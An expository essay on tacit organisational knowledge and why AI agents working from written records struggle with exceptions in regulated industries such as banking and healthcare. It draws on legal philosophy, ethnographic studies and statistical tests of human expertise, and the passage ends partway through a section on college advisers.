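# Tacit organisational knowledge and the limits of AI in handling exceptions in regulated industries

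## Written rules, exceptions and what the record leaves out

Tacit organisational knowledge is what an organisation's staff know and use in their work but have not put into words, and in some cases could not. It matters most when a written rule does not fit a case. Banks, insurers, hospitals and public agencies settle most of their cases by written rules, but experienced employees often handle unusual ones using knowledge that is not in any file, such as whose word can be trusted or how an inspector interprets a particular clause.

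Some of this work now goes to AI agents. An AI agent uses a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) to read a case and choose actions, which it carries out through software tools. It works from the record, which is everything about a case that it can read in files, databases, messages and written policies. The difficult cases are exceptions, where applying the written rule as it stands would defeat the rule's purpose, conflict with another rule or give a result that competent staff would reject.

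### Why rules run out

Economists who study contracts explain why even careful drafting leaves exceptions. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2026) borrows a definition from Scott and Triantis, in which a complete contract "specifies obligations in every possible state of the world". Hardly any real contract does this, because negotiating and drafting cost money and people can foresee and think through only so much. Some gaps are deliberate. An athlete may avoid asking for an injury clause because the request would reveal an old injury, and the contract then doesn't cover the event most likely to matter.

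Company policies are incomplete for the same reasons. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a payment can combine in more than a million ways, too many for a compliance department to write a clause for each. Drafters instead use general terms, such as "vehicle" or "associated person", that each cover many cases.

General words can leave it unclear which cases a rule covers, a problem the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called open texture. His example was a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. In a 1958 passage reproduced on Harvard's *Legal Theory* pages, Hart says the rule plainly covers a car, then asks about bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. He argues that a general word has a "core of settled meaning" surrounded by a "penumbra of debatable cases".

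Hart returned to the rule banning vehicles from the park in *The Concept of Law*, published in the early 1960s. Its chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* traces the problem beyond language to two handicaps that all rule-makers share. They do not know every combination of circumstances the future will bring, and partly for that reason they have not fully settled what they want. Whoever banned vehicles had decided that quiet in the park was worth the loss of cars and buses, but had not weighed it against children's pleasure in electric toy cars, having never thought of them. When a toy car turns up, an official cannot find the answer in the rule and has to choose, and that choice makes the rule's aim a little more definite.

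Courts face the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* (2002) describes Garner v Burr, an English case of 1951. A statute made it an offence to use a vehicle on the road without pneumatic tyres. Lawrence Burr fitted iron wheels to his chicken coop and pulled it behind his tractor. The magistrates acquitted him, apparently because they thought that a chicken coop was not a vehicle. The appeal court reversed their decision, partly because the regulations existed to protect road surfaces, which iron wheels damage. Both courts knew what "vehicle" means in English, but they disagreed about the word's effect in a criminal statute with that purpose. Under a tax on vehicles, the right answer might have been different.

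Lon Fuller, Hart's opponent in a 1958 exchange in the *Harvard Law Review*, thought that even the core was less settled than Hart supposed. Schauer's *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* summarises Fuller's view as being that the wording of a rule never decides a case on its own. Fuller's counterexample was a military truck in working order that local patriots want to mount in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle on any reading, but keeping it out would do nothing for peace and quiet. Even if Fuller's general thesis is doubtful, the example shows that exceptions also arise where the words are clear, and a reader who looks only for doubtful terms will miss them.

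Drafting rules more tightly moves the problem elsewhere. Hart accepted that fixing the meaning of every term makes rules more predictable, but it also settles "in the dark" a range of cases that nobody has yet seen. Rules for interpreting rules do not help much either, because they also consist of general words.

Some rules fail more often than others. Hart's example of a reliable rule is the ban on killing, which needs only a few exceptions, such as self-defence, because so little can outweigh a death. Most business rules are less reliable. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues cite workflow research that found exceptions outside a process's original design to be "surprisingly frequent".

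### Knowledge that people cannot state

Staff handle such cases partly through knowledge that they would struggle to explain. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): "We can know more than we can tell." A person can recognise a friend's face in a crowd without knowing how. People acquire such abilities through practice, often alongside someone who already has them. Firms depend on them too. Henry Bessemer sold the patent for his steelmaking process to buyers who could not get it to work and sued him. He eventually founded his own steel company, because he could make the process work even though he had failed to explain how.

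In 2014 the labour economist David Autor applied Polanyi's remark to automation, giving the name "Polanyi's paradox" to the observation that people perform many tasks well without being able to state the rules they follow. A conventional computer program consists of rules that somebody has stated, so programmers could automate bookkeeping long before anyone could automate writing a persuasive argument. *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* (Autor, 2024) describes the paradox as a major constraint on what traditional computers could do in professional work. A doctor choosing a treatment for a cancer patient has to know the rules and then exercise judgement about the individual case.

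In the same essay, Autor argues that the constraint has loosened. A machine-learning system finds patterns in examples, so nobody has to state the rule first. He calls AI "remarkably effective at acquiring tacit knowledge". Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, write that before AI, the main tools that could learn from context and experience were work animals. A machine also doesn't have to do a task the way people do, as long as the results are good enough.

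The argument is sound as far as it goes, and results in machine learning support it. Strong Go players often cannot say why a move is good, yet in 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind that had learned in part from earlier games, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's top players, by four games to one. But Go is an unusually favourable case, because practically everything that bears on the next move is on the board, while a bank's file may omit information that bears on a decision.

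Suppose ten stopped payments have identical entries in the record. Staff rightly release seven and hold three because of things they learned by telephone. A system trained on these ten cases can estimate that release is right 70% of the time, but it cannot identify which seven to release. If it is designed only to be right as often as possible, it will release all ten and be wrong about three. Ten thousand more examples of the same sort would make the 70% estimate more reliable but would not reduce the error rate. Sometimes the record holds a trace of the missing fact, such as a log entry showing that a call took place, and a system can then do better. Without such a trace, a more capable model would be no more accurate.

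Hart noticed a related weakness in teaching by example. A father takes off his hat in church and tells his son to watch how one behaves. The boy has to work out which details matter, such as whether he could use his left hand or must put the hat under the seat. He manages because he has a general sense of what adults think important and what kind of occasion this is. A system that learns from past decisions also has to work out which details mattered in every file, and some of those decisions depended on a conversation that nobody wrote down.

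It therefore matters whether the missing knowledge is tacit or merely unwritten. A nurse may have heard from a patient's daughter that he cannot read the labels on his medicines. She can repeat this ordinary fact in one sentence, and it is missing from the record only because she has not typed it in. Her feeling that the same patient looks worse than his readings is closer to what Polanyi meant by tacit knowledge. She may be right, and have been right many times before, yet be unable to tell a colleague what she is responding to. The term "unrecorded context" covers both kinds of knowledge and means any fact or understanding that bears on a case but is missing from the record.

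These two kinds of missing knowledge need different remedies. Somebody can record the fact about the labels, but until they do, a system can't learn it from other patients' files. Asking the nurse to write down her feeling may yield little, but a system trained on many patients might learn to pick up the same signs if they leave some mark in the data. Autor's point about learning by example therefore applies to skills like hers, but not to information from a telephone call. Organisations also leave other kinds of context unwritten, some of them on purpose.

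### What marks a regulated industry

Every office has exceptions and unwritten knowledge. They matter more in regulated industries because of the conditions firms operate under. A firm needs a licence from a public authority to do business, and can lose it. A supervisor, here meaning a public authority, oversees the firm's conduct. The firm must keep records and, for many decisions, give reasons. A wrong decision can seriously harm outsiders who had no say in it. Public agencies don't fit this description exactly, because they act under statutes and need no licence, but the duties to keep records and give reasons apply to them at least as strongly.

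Supervisors exist partly to deal with open texture. Hart describes fields in which circumstances vary so much that a legislature cannot usefully write uniform rules in advance. Instead, it sets a very general standard, such as a "fair rate" or a "safe system" of work, and leaves a specialist body to decide what that means for a given industry, sometimes after hearing arguments from both sides. This lets people who know the trade work out the details, but it also means that a firm needs to know how the supervisor currently interprets the standard as well as its text. The firm learns some of that interpretation from published guidance and some from conversation.

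Tacit knowledge is useful to staff in regulated industries, but their duties to keep records and give reasons limit their freedom to act on it. A clerk who releases a payment because the customer has always seemed honest must record a reason, and "has always seemed honest" may not satisfy an inspector. There are good grounds for this strictness, since an unwritten reason can as easily be favouritism as insight.

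### An invented example: the charity payment

In a hypothetical example, a bank screens its payments against sanctions lists, which name people and organisations that a government forbids others to deal with. When a payment matches an entry, the screening software stops it and an AI agent reviews it. The agent can release the payment, keep it blocked, or pass the case to a member of staff, which is called escalation.

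One of the stopped payments is on its way to a relief charity. The record shows a match and no licence in force. (A licence in this setting is a permission from the sanctions authority for dealings that would otherwise be illegal. It has nothing to do with the bank's own licence to operate.) People at the bank know rather more:

- The relationship manager, who looks after the charity's account, has heard by telephone that the authority has renewed the charity's licence.
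- The bank's supervisor has said in a meeting that it dislikes blanket blocking, the practice of refusing a whole class of payments without examining each one.
- A parliamentary committee is looking into charities that have lost their bank accounts.

The news about the licence is a plain fact that the manager could enter in a minute. The supervisor's remark is harder to handle. Anyone at the meeting can write down the words, but staff who have dealt with that supervisor for years will probably be better than a newcomer at judging how much weight to give the remark. The committee's inquiry may be public knowledge and still be missing from the record because nobody thought of it as part of a payment file.

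None of this makes it lawful to release the money. The telephone call is hearsay until somebody sees the licence, and a genuine licence may cover different payments or a period that has not yet begun. The supervisor's dislike of a general practice does not authorise any particular payment. The committee's interest means a mistake would do more public damage, but it does not change sanctions law. The three facts do justify an enquiry before the bank refuses the payment for good. The bank should ask the charity for the licence, confirm it with the authority that issued it, and compare its terms with the payment.

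Only that enquiry can establish whether the case is an exception. If the licence is in force and covers the payment, the bank's rule of blocking every match without a licence on file has stopped a payment that the sanctions authority expressly allows. If the licence has lapsed or covers something else, the block is correct, and a sympathetic manager who released the payment could put the bank in breach of the law. The record is the same in both situations, so an agent could read all of it and apply the rule correctly without being able to tell which situation it was in.

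## Kinds of knowledge that organisations leave unwritten

The facts missing from the charity's file came from conversations and the news, and so does much other unrecorded context. It may concern how far to trust a person, who will object to a decision, or how a supervisor interprets a rule. Staff also depend on workarounds, the unofficial steps that keep an official procedure going.

Why people leave something unwritten affects whether an AI agent could ever use it. They may be unable to put it into words, or nobody may have asked them to. Writing it down may take more time than it seems worth, or the facts may change so fast that a note would soon be wrong. People also keep things out of files because a court could order the firm to disclose those files, or to avoid embarrassing a colleague.

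### Informal relationships

Duke University's hospital introduced Sepsis Watch, a machine-learning system that estimates an emergency patient's risk of sepsis, a deadly complication of infection that doctors can treat but often struggle to diagnose. In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins describe how the system disrupted working relationships, which nurses then had to repair. Rapid response nurses, who did not see the patients themselves, watched for alerts and phoned the attending physicians, the senior doctors in the emergency department. The nurses and doctors often had no previous relationship, and a nurse phoning an attending physician about a diagnosis reversed the usual chain of command. One nurse reacted with disbelief (PS News, 2023).

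The nurses made the arrangement work by using knowledge that was not in the software. They settled on one call a day to cover several high-risk patients, and timed it for when the doctors were least busy. According to Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*, which introduces a talk on the same research, the nurses used what they knew about the team's schedules and asked how the doctors were to gauge their moods.

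Some of this, such as "Ring once a day, at a quiet time", would be easy to write into a protocol. But a note about a particular doctor's temper would be out of date by the next shift, and would embarrass the doctor if they found it. Even a complete set of notes would not give an AI agent the nurses' standing with the doctors. Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, argues that human organisations rest on things like trust, identity and politics, while groups of AI agents rest on prompts, memory and permissions. This contrast is a premise of Liu's theory, and the paper's simulations do not test it. The events at Duke give it some support, because the nurses were building goodwill as well as gathering facts.

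Personal knowledge helps bank staff decide whose word to believe. *Managing Relationships* (Tolmie, Hughes and colleagues, 1998) follows a business manager at a large British bank, identified as Simon Douglas, through a customer's annual review. A year earlier the customer, "Graham Croft", one of two owners of a frozen meat company, had given plausible reasons for a dip in trade. Before the new meeting, Simon compared recent printouts with the form he had filled in after the previous year's meeting. The account was still losing cash, and Simon began to doubt what Graham had told him.

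Simon drove out to the business to find the real cause. He questioned Graham about the monthly figures, asking, for instance, whether they included the partners' own drawings. They also swapped stories about lottery wins. When Simon learned that an accountant had the only copy of the latest accounts, he asked for the accountant's name. Managers at the bank regularly collected names in this way and mentioned them to other customers who might know the same people. The observers found that managers based most of their decisions on personal knowledge of the customer, although the bank expected them to use its decision-making software. Afterwards, the managers justified those decisions in the records in terms the bank would accept.

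Because of that last step, an AI agent trained on thousands of these files would learn how managers justify loans, which may differ from how they choose them. But personal knowledge was not always the better guide, and in Simon's case the printouts made him doubt a man he knew.

*Virtual Organizations and the Customer*, by Hughes, Rouncefield and colleagues, describes a manager who had to act without such knowledge. He was covering for a sick colleague when a customer rang, urgently wanting a larger loan to pay the Inland Revenue, then Britain's tax authority. The manager could see a private loan of £38,000, a business loan of £20,000 and an overdraft of £29,000, but didn't know what the money had been for. He told the observer he would have known if the file had been his own. He could also have found out by reading it, but he didn't have time.

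Part of his difficulty was therefore speed, and an AI agent can read a thick file in seconds. The loan refusal that the observers in the same study describe in most detail had ordinary reasons, although one lending officer said that "a lot of it is just gut feeling". The customers wanted £68,000 to buy premises for a hairdressing business. The bank looked for a contribution of about a third of the price, and they had nothing to offer except a home. The officer also knew that one customer had run her account badly and was subject to an enforcement order. A credit-scoring program could have refused the loan on those facts.

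### Political sensitivities

Experienced staff often know which decisions will attract attention from a minister, a board member, a union or the press. Most documented examples are smaller in scale. At Duke, hospital managers saw the emergency department as the main place to diagnose sepsis. The department's doctors did not regard sepsis as a priority and complained that the system for scoring patients' risk limited their professional discretion, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. It would have helped a nurse about to ring one of those doctors to know about this disagreement, which could not be inferred from a patient's risk score.

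The bank that Hughes and colleagues observed created similar trouble for itself by sending standard letters to customers whose accounts were out of order. One recipient asked which "charm school" had taught the bank its sarcasm, and demanded an apology. Someone who knew the customer might have telephoned instead. A manager said that long-standing customers were especially likely to dislike the letters.

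Public agencies face these judgements on a larger scale. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (2026), the sociologist of science Harry Collins and the computer scientist Simon Thorne give the example of Covid lockdowns, where scientific advice had to allow for the public's willingness to obey. They doubt that computers could contribute much, because such judgements vary with moral codes and social settings that a language model can learn about only from what people have written. This seems too pessimistic about public opinion, which pollsters measure and a model can read about. But polls are less useful to an official who has to guess which of next week's decisions the minister will want to hear about first.

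None of these cases involves a minister or a company board. People who keep such matters out of the files are unlikely to explain them to a visiting researcher, so evidence is hardest to get where the motive for silence is strongest. They have reason to write nothing down, because a court may order a firm to hand over a note saying that a director is friendly with the customer, and a public agency may have to release a similar note under freedom-of-information law. Sensitivities also expire. The committee looking into charities' bank accounts will matter much less to the bank once it has reported.

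### Regulatory nuance

Once a firm knows how its supervisor reads a broad standard, its staff have to turn that reading into daily practice. *Rule Following as Skillful Practice*, a case study of two branches of a Dutch bank, describes this kind of process. According to the study, formal rules are general and ambiguous, and they become workable when staff build particular versions of them into skilled routines. The study concerns management control inside the bank, so it bears on how any written rule comes to have a practical meaning, but it is not evidence of what a supervisor said or tolerated.

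Sometimes an organisation may have no tacit standard at all. Hendorf's *Regulated, Interconnected, Stalled* reports a one-hour discussion in 2026 among 20 practitioners from banking, pharmaceuticals and other regulated fields about why their AI projects had stalled. In many of their firms, compliance staff could not tell engineers what would be good enough for approval. Work that passed one day could fail the next, and nobody could explain why. Hendorf, a consultant, moderated the session, the speakers are anonymous, and they were discussing the approval of software rather than decisions on customers' cases. Their complaint still suggests that an outsider who hears "it depends" may assume the compliance department has a tacit standard when it has never settled on one.

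Staff who know what a supervisor will accept have reasons to be careful about writing it down. An inspector's successor may take a different view. A memo recording that an inspector "does not mind" a practice gives the firm no permission it can rely on later, and it is evidence that the firm knew it was departing from the rule. The supervisor's dislike of blanket blocking is safer to put in the minutes, because acting on it means examining payments more carefully. Staff would probably hesitate longer to record a remark that seemed to excuse them from a check.

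### Workarounds

Hospitals supply the clearest examples of workarounds. In *It's like sending a message in a bottle*, Lafferty, Harrod and colleagues (2021) used the theory of workarounds to study how doctors and nurses communicated at four US hospitals, spending two weeks at each in 2017. Some of the technology carried messages in only one direction, so a nurse who uses it has to find out some other way whether the doctor has seen a message.

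Piras and Zanutto (2016), in *Tinkering Around Healthcare Infrastructures*, used interviews and observation to reconstruct the history of a long-used hospital information system. They concluded that the system was effective largely because of what they call "junction work", in which nurses kept data flowing between separate electronic systems. Paper documents and older technology remained alongside the system and were difficult to remove.

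People have little reason to describe a workaround that succeeds. Managers see the data arrive in the right place and do not ask how it got there. A nurse who uses a workaround may think it too trivial to mention, or may not want to admit departing from the official procedure. If an AI agent then takes over the work and follows the official procedure exactly, the hospital may discover that the procedure never worked without the workaround.

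### Which barriers are practical

Most of these reasons for not writing are matters of effort, habit or caution. Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, offers a way to separate them from deeper obstacles. He divides tacit knowledge by what prevents people from stating it:

- Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if somebody made the effort.
- Somatic tacit knowledge is what our bodies can do without our being able to describe how, such as balancing on a bicycle.
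- Collective tacit knowledge depends on understanding a society or group well enough to judge what is appropriate in a new situation.

Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers of his book, says relational knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". Somebody may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what another person needs to be told. He thinks people could in principle make both relational and somatic knowledge explicit. He thinks they cannot do the same for collective knowledge "as far as we can foresee", meaning that small steps from what we know now will not be enough, though he does not rule out a breakthrough. In his example, machines can take over much of a master baker's work, but deciding how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable requires social judgement.

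Under this division, relational knowledge includes the news about the charity's licence, the doctors' schedules, the purpose of the old loans and most of the nurses' junction work. It also includes what people leave unwritten for fear of disclosure, since they are keeping it secret. A nurse's ability to see that a patient is getting worse may be partly somatic. The best candidates for collective knowledge are judgements such as how much weight to give a supervisor's aside, or whether a joke about the lottery will put a customer at ease or offend him.

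Staff may find it hard to tell which kind of tacit knowledge they have. Collins says that the kinds usually occur together and feel alike to a learner, who has to spend time with somebody who knows. He admits that he mixed them up in his earlier writing. His first paper, from 1974, described scientists learning to build a new kind of laser, and he now regards much of their tacit knowledge as relational. A manager who sincerely believes that nobody could write down how a job works may therefore be mostly wrong.

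The social theorist Stephen Turner disputes the category of collective knowledge. In *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013), he argues that Collins confuses "collective" with "social". In his view, the evidence shows only that people interact and does not establish that a group has a further body of knowledge. If he is right, two compliance officers who believe they share a sense of what the supervisor wants may each have formed a slightly different one from different conversations. That would weaken the case that a machine with access to enough of those conversations must fail.

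Collins and Thorne apply the older argument to language models, using Collins's earlier survey of a small group of gravitational-wave physicists. He sent them a paper by a physics professor that attacked the standard way of detecting the waves. One praised its text, equations and figures, but all declined to study it further. They had never heard of the author or the journal, the same few names kept citing one another, and something about the style was wrong. Collins and Thorne argue that scientists acquire this judgement largely by talking within closed groups of experts, and that language models "cannot or do not currently access" such talk.

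An AI system that does not currently have some piece of knowledge may still be able to get it. A program can look up an author's publications and count how often a journal's contributors cite one another, although Collins and Thorne doubt that anyone could say how much mutual citation is too much. They also treat emails and text messages between people who know each other as a continuation of conversation. An AI agent with access to a bank's messages would therefore have access to part of the staff's conversation, though colleagues leave out what they both already know.

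*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) contrasts Collins and Thorne's view with Budding's argument that language models can acquire tacit knowledge in a sense defined by the philosopher Martin Davies. Davies's definition concerns how a system's internal states are organised and what they cause, whereas Collins and Thorne are concerned with which human conversations reach the system. Budding could therefore be right that models can acquire tacit knowledge in Davies's sense, even if a bank's model has no information about a telephone call made yesterday.

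### A comparison of aviation, healthcare and nuclear power

If practical barriers were the only reason knowledge goes unwritten, an industry that worked hard enough at recording it should have solved most of the problem. *An Integrated Model for the Institutionalisation of Tacit Knowledge in Safety-Critical Environments*, by Maungwa, Mabaso and colleagues, allows a rough comparison. It combines a scoping review, which maps the themes and gaps in a body of research, with an analysis of manuals, policies and reports from bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency and the International Civil Aviation Organization. The first searches found little, so the team added terms such as "knowledge retention" and "knowledge loss".

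They found that in aviation, healthcare and the nuclear industry, formal systems held procedures and data, while staff passed on experience through mentoring and conversation. The sectors differed in how much organised effort they had put into retaining knowledge. Aviation tended to react to the loss of knowledge when people retired, and healthcare was fragmented and relied on teamwork. The nuclear industry had succession plans, knowledge repositories and policies covering its staff and computer systems, but it still depended on mentoring and contact between experts.

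The nuclear result fits Collins's claim that some knowledge is hard to put into writing, but it also fits the more ordinary explanation that the repositories are awkward to use and asking a colleague is quicker. The study cannot show which is right because it included no interviews or observation of people at work. An official manual may stress the importance of tacit knowledge without containing any. Searching for papers on "tacit knowledge" also tends to find work by researchers who already consider the idea useful.

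Two of the four authors work for the training academy of South Africa's air traffic company, and that company's reports are among the documents they analysed. All four left out finance, citing differences in how immediate the risks are and how central people are to the decisions. Their results therefore apply to banks and insurers only by analogy.

### Favouritism, prejudice and old habits

Unwritten practice also protects decisions that staff would find hard to defend on paper. *Just This Once...Please?*, an undated article on the trade site BankersOnline, tells bank employees that they make exceptions "time and time again", bending policies and sometimes laws. It describes staff breaking rules on endorsements and overdrafts every day, though it gives no figures to support the claim. The article gives good customer service as the motive, but someone still chooses which customers get an exception.

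Tolmie and colleagues show how that choice could become unfair. Simon, a bank manager, built a personal bond with his customers through jokes, shared acquaintances and local stories, and managers like him then relied on personal knowledge when they made decisions. A newcomer with an equally sound business would have no acquaintances in common with him. The observers did not compare how the bank treated newcomers and customers its managers knew, so their work shows how favouritism could arise but not how much of it there was.

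Some of the bank's staff saw the case for uniformity. A lending manager told Hughes and colleagues that a customer should get the same treatment in Manchester as in Southampton. Centralisation meant losing some local knowledge, because staff had built it up in branches with a few thousand customers and the new structure served nearly a million. But staff already had little personal knowledge of many customers. One branch manager had a printout listing 14,000 customers, most of whom he never saw.

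Prejudice is harder to separate from expertise. The physicists in Collins's survey were probably right to ignore the paper, and nobody can read everything. But never having heard of an author is a poor reason to reject his equations, and physicists who used that shortcut would also dismiss a sound paper by an outsider. A lender who is wary of unfamiliar names could make the same mistake and believe he was relying on experience. Old habits raise a similar problem. In the hospital that Piras and Zanutto studied, a visitor could not have told by looking which of the surviving paper forms were obsolete and which the electronic system still depended on.

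People may also claim tacit knowledge because the claim is useful to them. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, argues that the blurred line between tacit and explicit knowledge has been used strategically in labour conflicts and by professions to protect their autonomy. He would rather study how people use the distinction in such disputes than treat tacit knowledge as something they possess. The doctors' complaint about Sepsis Watch could reflect real tacit knowledge or a self-serving claim to it. An emergency physician quoted in Elish's *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (2018) said of sepsis that "we just don't know", and hoped that the system would help. With so much uncertain, a doctor who resists an alert may be drawing on long experience or defending his rank. Asking him to explain would not settle which, because he may be unable to explain a sound judgement or may invent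 a reason for a bad one.

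## Testing whether staff know something the record omits

When staff cannot explain a judgement, an organisation can compare their past judgements with the outcomes. If a doctor notices things the files omit, her decisions should match patients' outcomes more closely than the files alone can account for. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a statistical test.

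### Why accuracy is not enough

A simpler test, comparing how often the expert and an algorithm are right, can mislead. Alur and colleagues imagine an outcome that depends on a recorded feature, an unrecorded feature and chance. The algorithm weighs the recorded feature perfectly but has no data on the unrecorded one. The expert sees both, but judges each only as high or low and is somewhat inconsistent. The algorithm can be much more accurate than she is, even though she has useful information missing from its data.

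Another expert might look only at the recorded feature, judge it just as crudely, and also do worse than the algorithm. The process would lose information only if it dropped the expert who sees the unrecorded feature. Comparing the experts' scores with the algorithm's is not enough to identify that expert.

Cases with identical records, such as the ten stopped payments described earlier, avoid this difficulty. No algorithm that works only from the record can tell them apart. If staff can do so more often than chance would predict, they must be using something outside the record.

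### How the test works

For each past case, the test needs the recorded features (X), the human judgement (H) and the outcome (Y). It starts from the null hypothesis that Y is independent of H given X, or P(Y | X, H) = P(Y | X). If this is true, knowing the expert's judgement would not help someone who has read the record predict the outcome.

An analyst carries out the test in four steps:

1. Pair up cases whose records are identical, or as similar as possible.
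2. Count the mistakes in the experts' real judgements.
3. Toss a coin for each pair and, on heads, swap the two judgements while leaving the outcomes where they are. Count the mistakes again.
4. Repeat the swapping many times, and note how often the swapped judgements do better than the real ones.

An analyst can test whether experts use information missing from the record, without a theory of how they think, by swapping their judgements between two cases with the same record. If the experts use only the record, they can't tell the two cases apart, so swapping should remove mistakes about as often as it adds them. If swapping nearly always adds mistakes, the experts had information about the outcome that the record lacks.

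Suppose a bank finds ten pairs of stopped payments with matching records. In each pair, one payment later proved lawful and the other did not, and a compliance officer released one and blocked the other. The test leaves out pairs with the same judgement or the same outcome, because swapping the outcomes within them would not change the number of correct judgements. The officer got nine of the ten pairs right. Under the null hypothesis, each pair is a fair coin toss, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely results. Ten of these have exactly nine pairs right and one has all ten right. The probability of getting nine or more right by luck is therefore 11/1,024, or about 1.1%.

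Researchers commonly reject a null hypothesis when this probability is below 5%, so they would conclude the officer was using something outside the record. Eight correct pairs would not have been enough, because someone guessing would get eight or more right about 5.5% of the time. Even a clear pass does not show what the officer knew, because news of a licence heard by telephone would produce the same result as a practised feel for suspicious customers.

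Exact matches are often scarce, and near matches can cause false alarms because the officer may have reacted to the small recorded difference. Alur and colleagues show that this risk shrinks as the matches get closer, provided that experts treat nearly identical records in nearly the same way. That condition often fails in regulated firms. If a rule requires extra checks above £10,000, staff will rightly treat payments of £9,990 and £10,010 differently. An analyst would have to match payments on the same side of the threshold.

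### Emergency doctors and a bleeding score

Alur and colleagues tried the test on 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. Emergency doctors had to decide whom to admit. A standard measure, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, combines nine facts about a patient, such as blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin. Guidelines suggest that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home.

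The researchers treated each admission as a prediction that the patient would have a bad outcome. They defined a bad outcome as urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or a return to hospital within 30 days of going home. About 42% of the patients had a bad outcome.

| Way of deciding | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Admitted, of those with a bad outcome | Sent home, of those without one |
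|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' own decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The doctors made fewer correct decisions than either rule. But counting correct decisions treats an unnecessary night in hospital and sending home someone who is bleeding dangerously as equally bad. The rule with the most correct decisions would have sent home 27% of the patients who went on to have a bad outcome, which few hospitals would accept.

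The doctors nevertheless passed the test easily. The researchers formed 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values for all nine facts. Swapping the decisions within each pair would have added mistakes in 42 pairs and removed them in only 2. A result this lopsided would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times, so the doctors knew something that the score left out, though not necessarily much. Swapping made no difference in the other 956 pairs, partly because the doctors admitted 86% of patients and so seldom treated two similar ones differently.

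This result means that a system combining the doctors' judgement with the score could in principle beat the score alone, though somebody would still have to work out how to combine them. It does not mean that the doctors are better than the score overall. Alur and colleagues also warn against treating a failed test as a recommendation to automate, because there may be other reasons to want a person to decide.

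The test also depends on what the analyst counts as the record. Blood-thinning drugs make severe bleeding more likely, but they are not among the nine facts. A doctor can learn about them by asking the patient, but anyone who opened the patient's electronic file could also find them there if an earlier doctor had entered the prescription. Some of what the emergency doctors knew may therefore have been missing from the score but present in the file, and an AI agent that read the whole file might find it.

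To learn what such an agent would miss, a hospital would have to match patients on everything the agent can read. With thousands of entries and pages of free text, no two patients would be similar enough to match, and Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure does not scale to records like these. They suggest training one model with the experts' judgements and another without them, then comparing the two on new cases. An analyst can also match cases on a particular system's prediction. The test then shows whether staff add anything to that system, which may be all an organisation needs to know before buying it.

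### Cases that look alike to an algorithm

*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) uses a looser standard than identical records, called algorithmic indistinguishability. A group of cases S is indistinguishable to a class of models if no model in the class can usefully predict outcomes within the group. Formally, |Cov(f(X), Y | X ∈ S)| ≤ α for every model f in the class, where α is a small number and the covariance measures how much the model's predictions f(X) rise and fall with the outcomes Y.

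The method divides cases into such groups, then checks within each one whether the human judgements rise and fall with the outcomes. If they do, a simple formula fitted to that group uses them to adjust the prediction; otherwise it gives them no weight. Alur and colleagues prove that, within each group, the formula's average squared error is lower than that of any model in the class by at least 4Cov(Y, H)² − 2α. An organisation can therefore use human advice on just the kinds of case where it has helped before, even if the algorithm is better on average.

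One test of this compared three radiologists with eight models from a public competition on 500 chest X-rays. Overall, the radiologists were no better than the models at detecting atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung. But on 148 of the X-rays (29.6%), all eight models reported a collapse, so their results could not separate patients with a collapse from those without one. In this group, the first radiologist recognised 84.0% of the collapsed lungs and correctly cleared 42.9% of the others. The hospital could identify these cases in advance by checking whether all eight models reported a collapse.

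The practical gain is smaller than this suggests. The published percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapsed lung, so the models were right about 106 patients and the first radiologist about 107. Her advantage was in sorting the patients, since about 79% of those she reported as having a collapse did have one, compared with about 49% of those she cleared. Her clearing a patient is therefore a good reason to look again, but not to send the patient home.

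The radiologists had no unrecorded context, because they saw only the X-ray. They read the record differently from eight particular models, but a better model might read it as they did. A majority vote of five other radiologists determined the correct answers, so habits that the profession shares would count as accuracy.

Another experiment comes closer to testing whether people know something the data omit. Volunteers looked at photographs of teams who had tried an escape-room puzzle and guessed which had succeeded. A model given only 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages, was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best group of volunteers. Yet among photographs the model rated alike, the volunteers' guesses still helped predict which teams had succeeded. People may also outperform an algorithm only in certain cases. *Human versus Machine*,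 a comparison within a national college advising programme, found that advisers were slightly better than an algorithm at predicting the quality of the colleges students would attend, with their advantage concentrated among some of the students.

### College advisers who act on what they hear

Most staff also act on their predictions. A caseworker who spots a problem tries to solve it, and if she succeeds, her original worry looks mistaken. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) adapts the swapping test to such decisions. Its data came from a randomised trial at Georgia State University, in which five specially trained advisers used computer alerts about who was at risk to help them support students. Students in the programme were more likely to graduate than those with ordinary advisers.

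The cleaned data covered 424 students and 3,507 meetings. At each meeting, the adviser logged which of 20 listed steps they had taken, such as recommending a schedule or suggesting career counselling. The researchers paired students with similar details at enrolment, including school grades and family finances, and swapped the records of whether the adviser had taken a given step within each pair. They then looked for links between the step and a high grade average that term or enrolment in the next. They also looked for links with bad outcomes, because advisers help students in trouble.

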